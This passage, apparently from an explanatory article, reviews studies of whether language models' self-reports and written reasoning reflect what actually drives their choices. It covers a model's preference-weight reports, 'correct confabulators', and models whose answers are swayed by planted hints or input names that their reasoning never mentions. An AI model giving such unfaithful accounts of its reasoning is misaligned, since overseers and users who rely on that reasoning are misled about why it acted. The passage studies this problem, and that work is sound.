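The researchers had never trained the model to report its weights, and its reports became accurate much later than its choices did. After 1,000 training steps, the weights fitted to its choices correlated .82 with the intended weights, but the weights it reported correlated only about .25 with the fitted ones. After 3,000 steps, the correlations were .92 and .83.

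They then built 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair learned the same new shopper's preferences and chose well, but the one that started from the early version reported badly, while the one that started from the late version reported accurately. For each model, the researchers estimated how much each part of the newly added weights contributed to its choices and to its reports. They then measured how similar the two patterns were, with 1 meaning the same and about 0 meaning unrelated. The similarity averaged .34 for the accurate reporters and .08 for the inaccurate ones.

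To check these estimates, the researchers turned on only the parts that seemed most important for one task and measured their effect on the other. The models that reported accurately needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover a given share of the full effect, so their choices and reports seem to have relied on more shared parts.

However, the two groups' scores overlapped, so the method cannot reliably classify a single model. In this comparison, all the accurate reporters came from the late version and all the inaccurate ones from the early version, so some other effect of longer training could have contributed to the difference. The method has only been tried on simple preferences with five attributes.

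Atkinson and colleagues also raise the possibility of a "correct confabulator", a model whose reports are accurate but come from a different mechanism than its choices. Further training might change the model's choices without changing its reports, which would then be inaccurate. An expert who follows a taught rule and later recites it from memory could be similar.

### Where the comparison with people breaks down

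Researchers can give a model a random set of preferences and then check whether it reports them correctly, which they cannot do with a doctor. They can also have a model judge two versions of the same case in separate conversations, so the first judgement can't influence the second, whereas Nisbett and Bellows's readers each saw only one version of the job applicant's file. Researchers can measure how much a model's answers vary by chance by having it judge the same version 30 times.

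Outside observers are harder to find for models than for people. Language models from different developers learn from much of the same text, so another model may describe the tested model accurately because it decides in the same way. If both models described the tested model equally accurately, that would be weak evidence that the tested model has no special access to its own workings. Plunkett and colleagues avoid this problem by using random weights, which no other model has learned.

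Results for one model also may not apply to its next version. The reports from Atkinson and colleagues' model went from poor to accurate after 2,000 more steps of the same training, so a developer would need to repeat the test after each round of training.

### What experts can find in a model's written reasoning

A doctor who reads a model's reasoning can catch a wrong drug dose, a misread test result or a citation that does not support the claim. The doctor can also notice when a conclusion does not follow from the findings, or when the reasoning leaves out a dangerous alternative diagnosis. These checks are useful even if the reasoning played no part in producing the model's answer, because a patient or colleague may act on the reasoning.

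Experts cannot find an influence that the text doesn't mention. A programmer who checked Gemma's explanation of the code would see that the range should be 2 to 11, but would have no reason to suspect that the names of the inputs had influenced the model. An ethicist might find the principle GPT-5.2 cited respectable, because only the swapped version shows that the model applied it inconsistently.

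Influences are especially hard to spot when they lead to the right answer. When Afolabi and colleagues planted correct hints, the three models' accuracy rose from 86–92% to 99–100%, so the models must have got some questions right only because of the hint. A physician could have read a sound argument for each of these answers, found nothing to correct, and concluded that the model could diagnose such patients without help.

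To find out whether a hint affected the model's answer, an evaluator would have to remove the hint and run the model again. In a hospital, that could mean deleting the referring doctor's opinion from the notes. The expert can help choose what else to alter, such as a finding cited as decisive in the model's explanation or a detail that should make no difference. The evaluator should run the original and altered versions several times each to avoid mistaking random variation for an effect.
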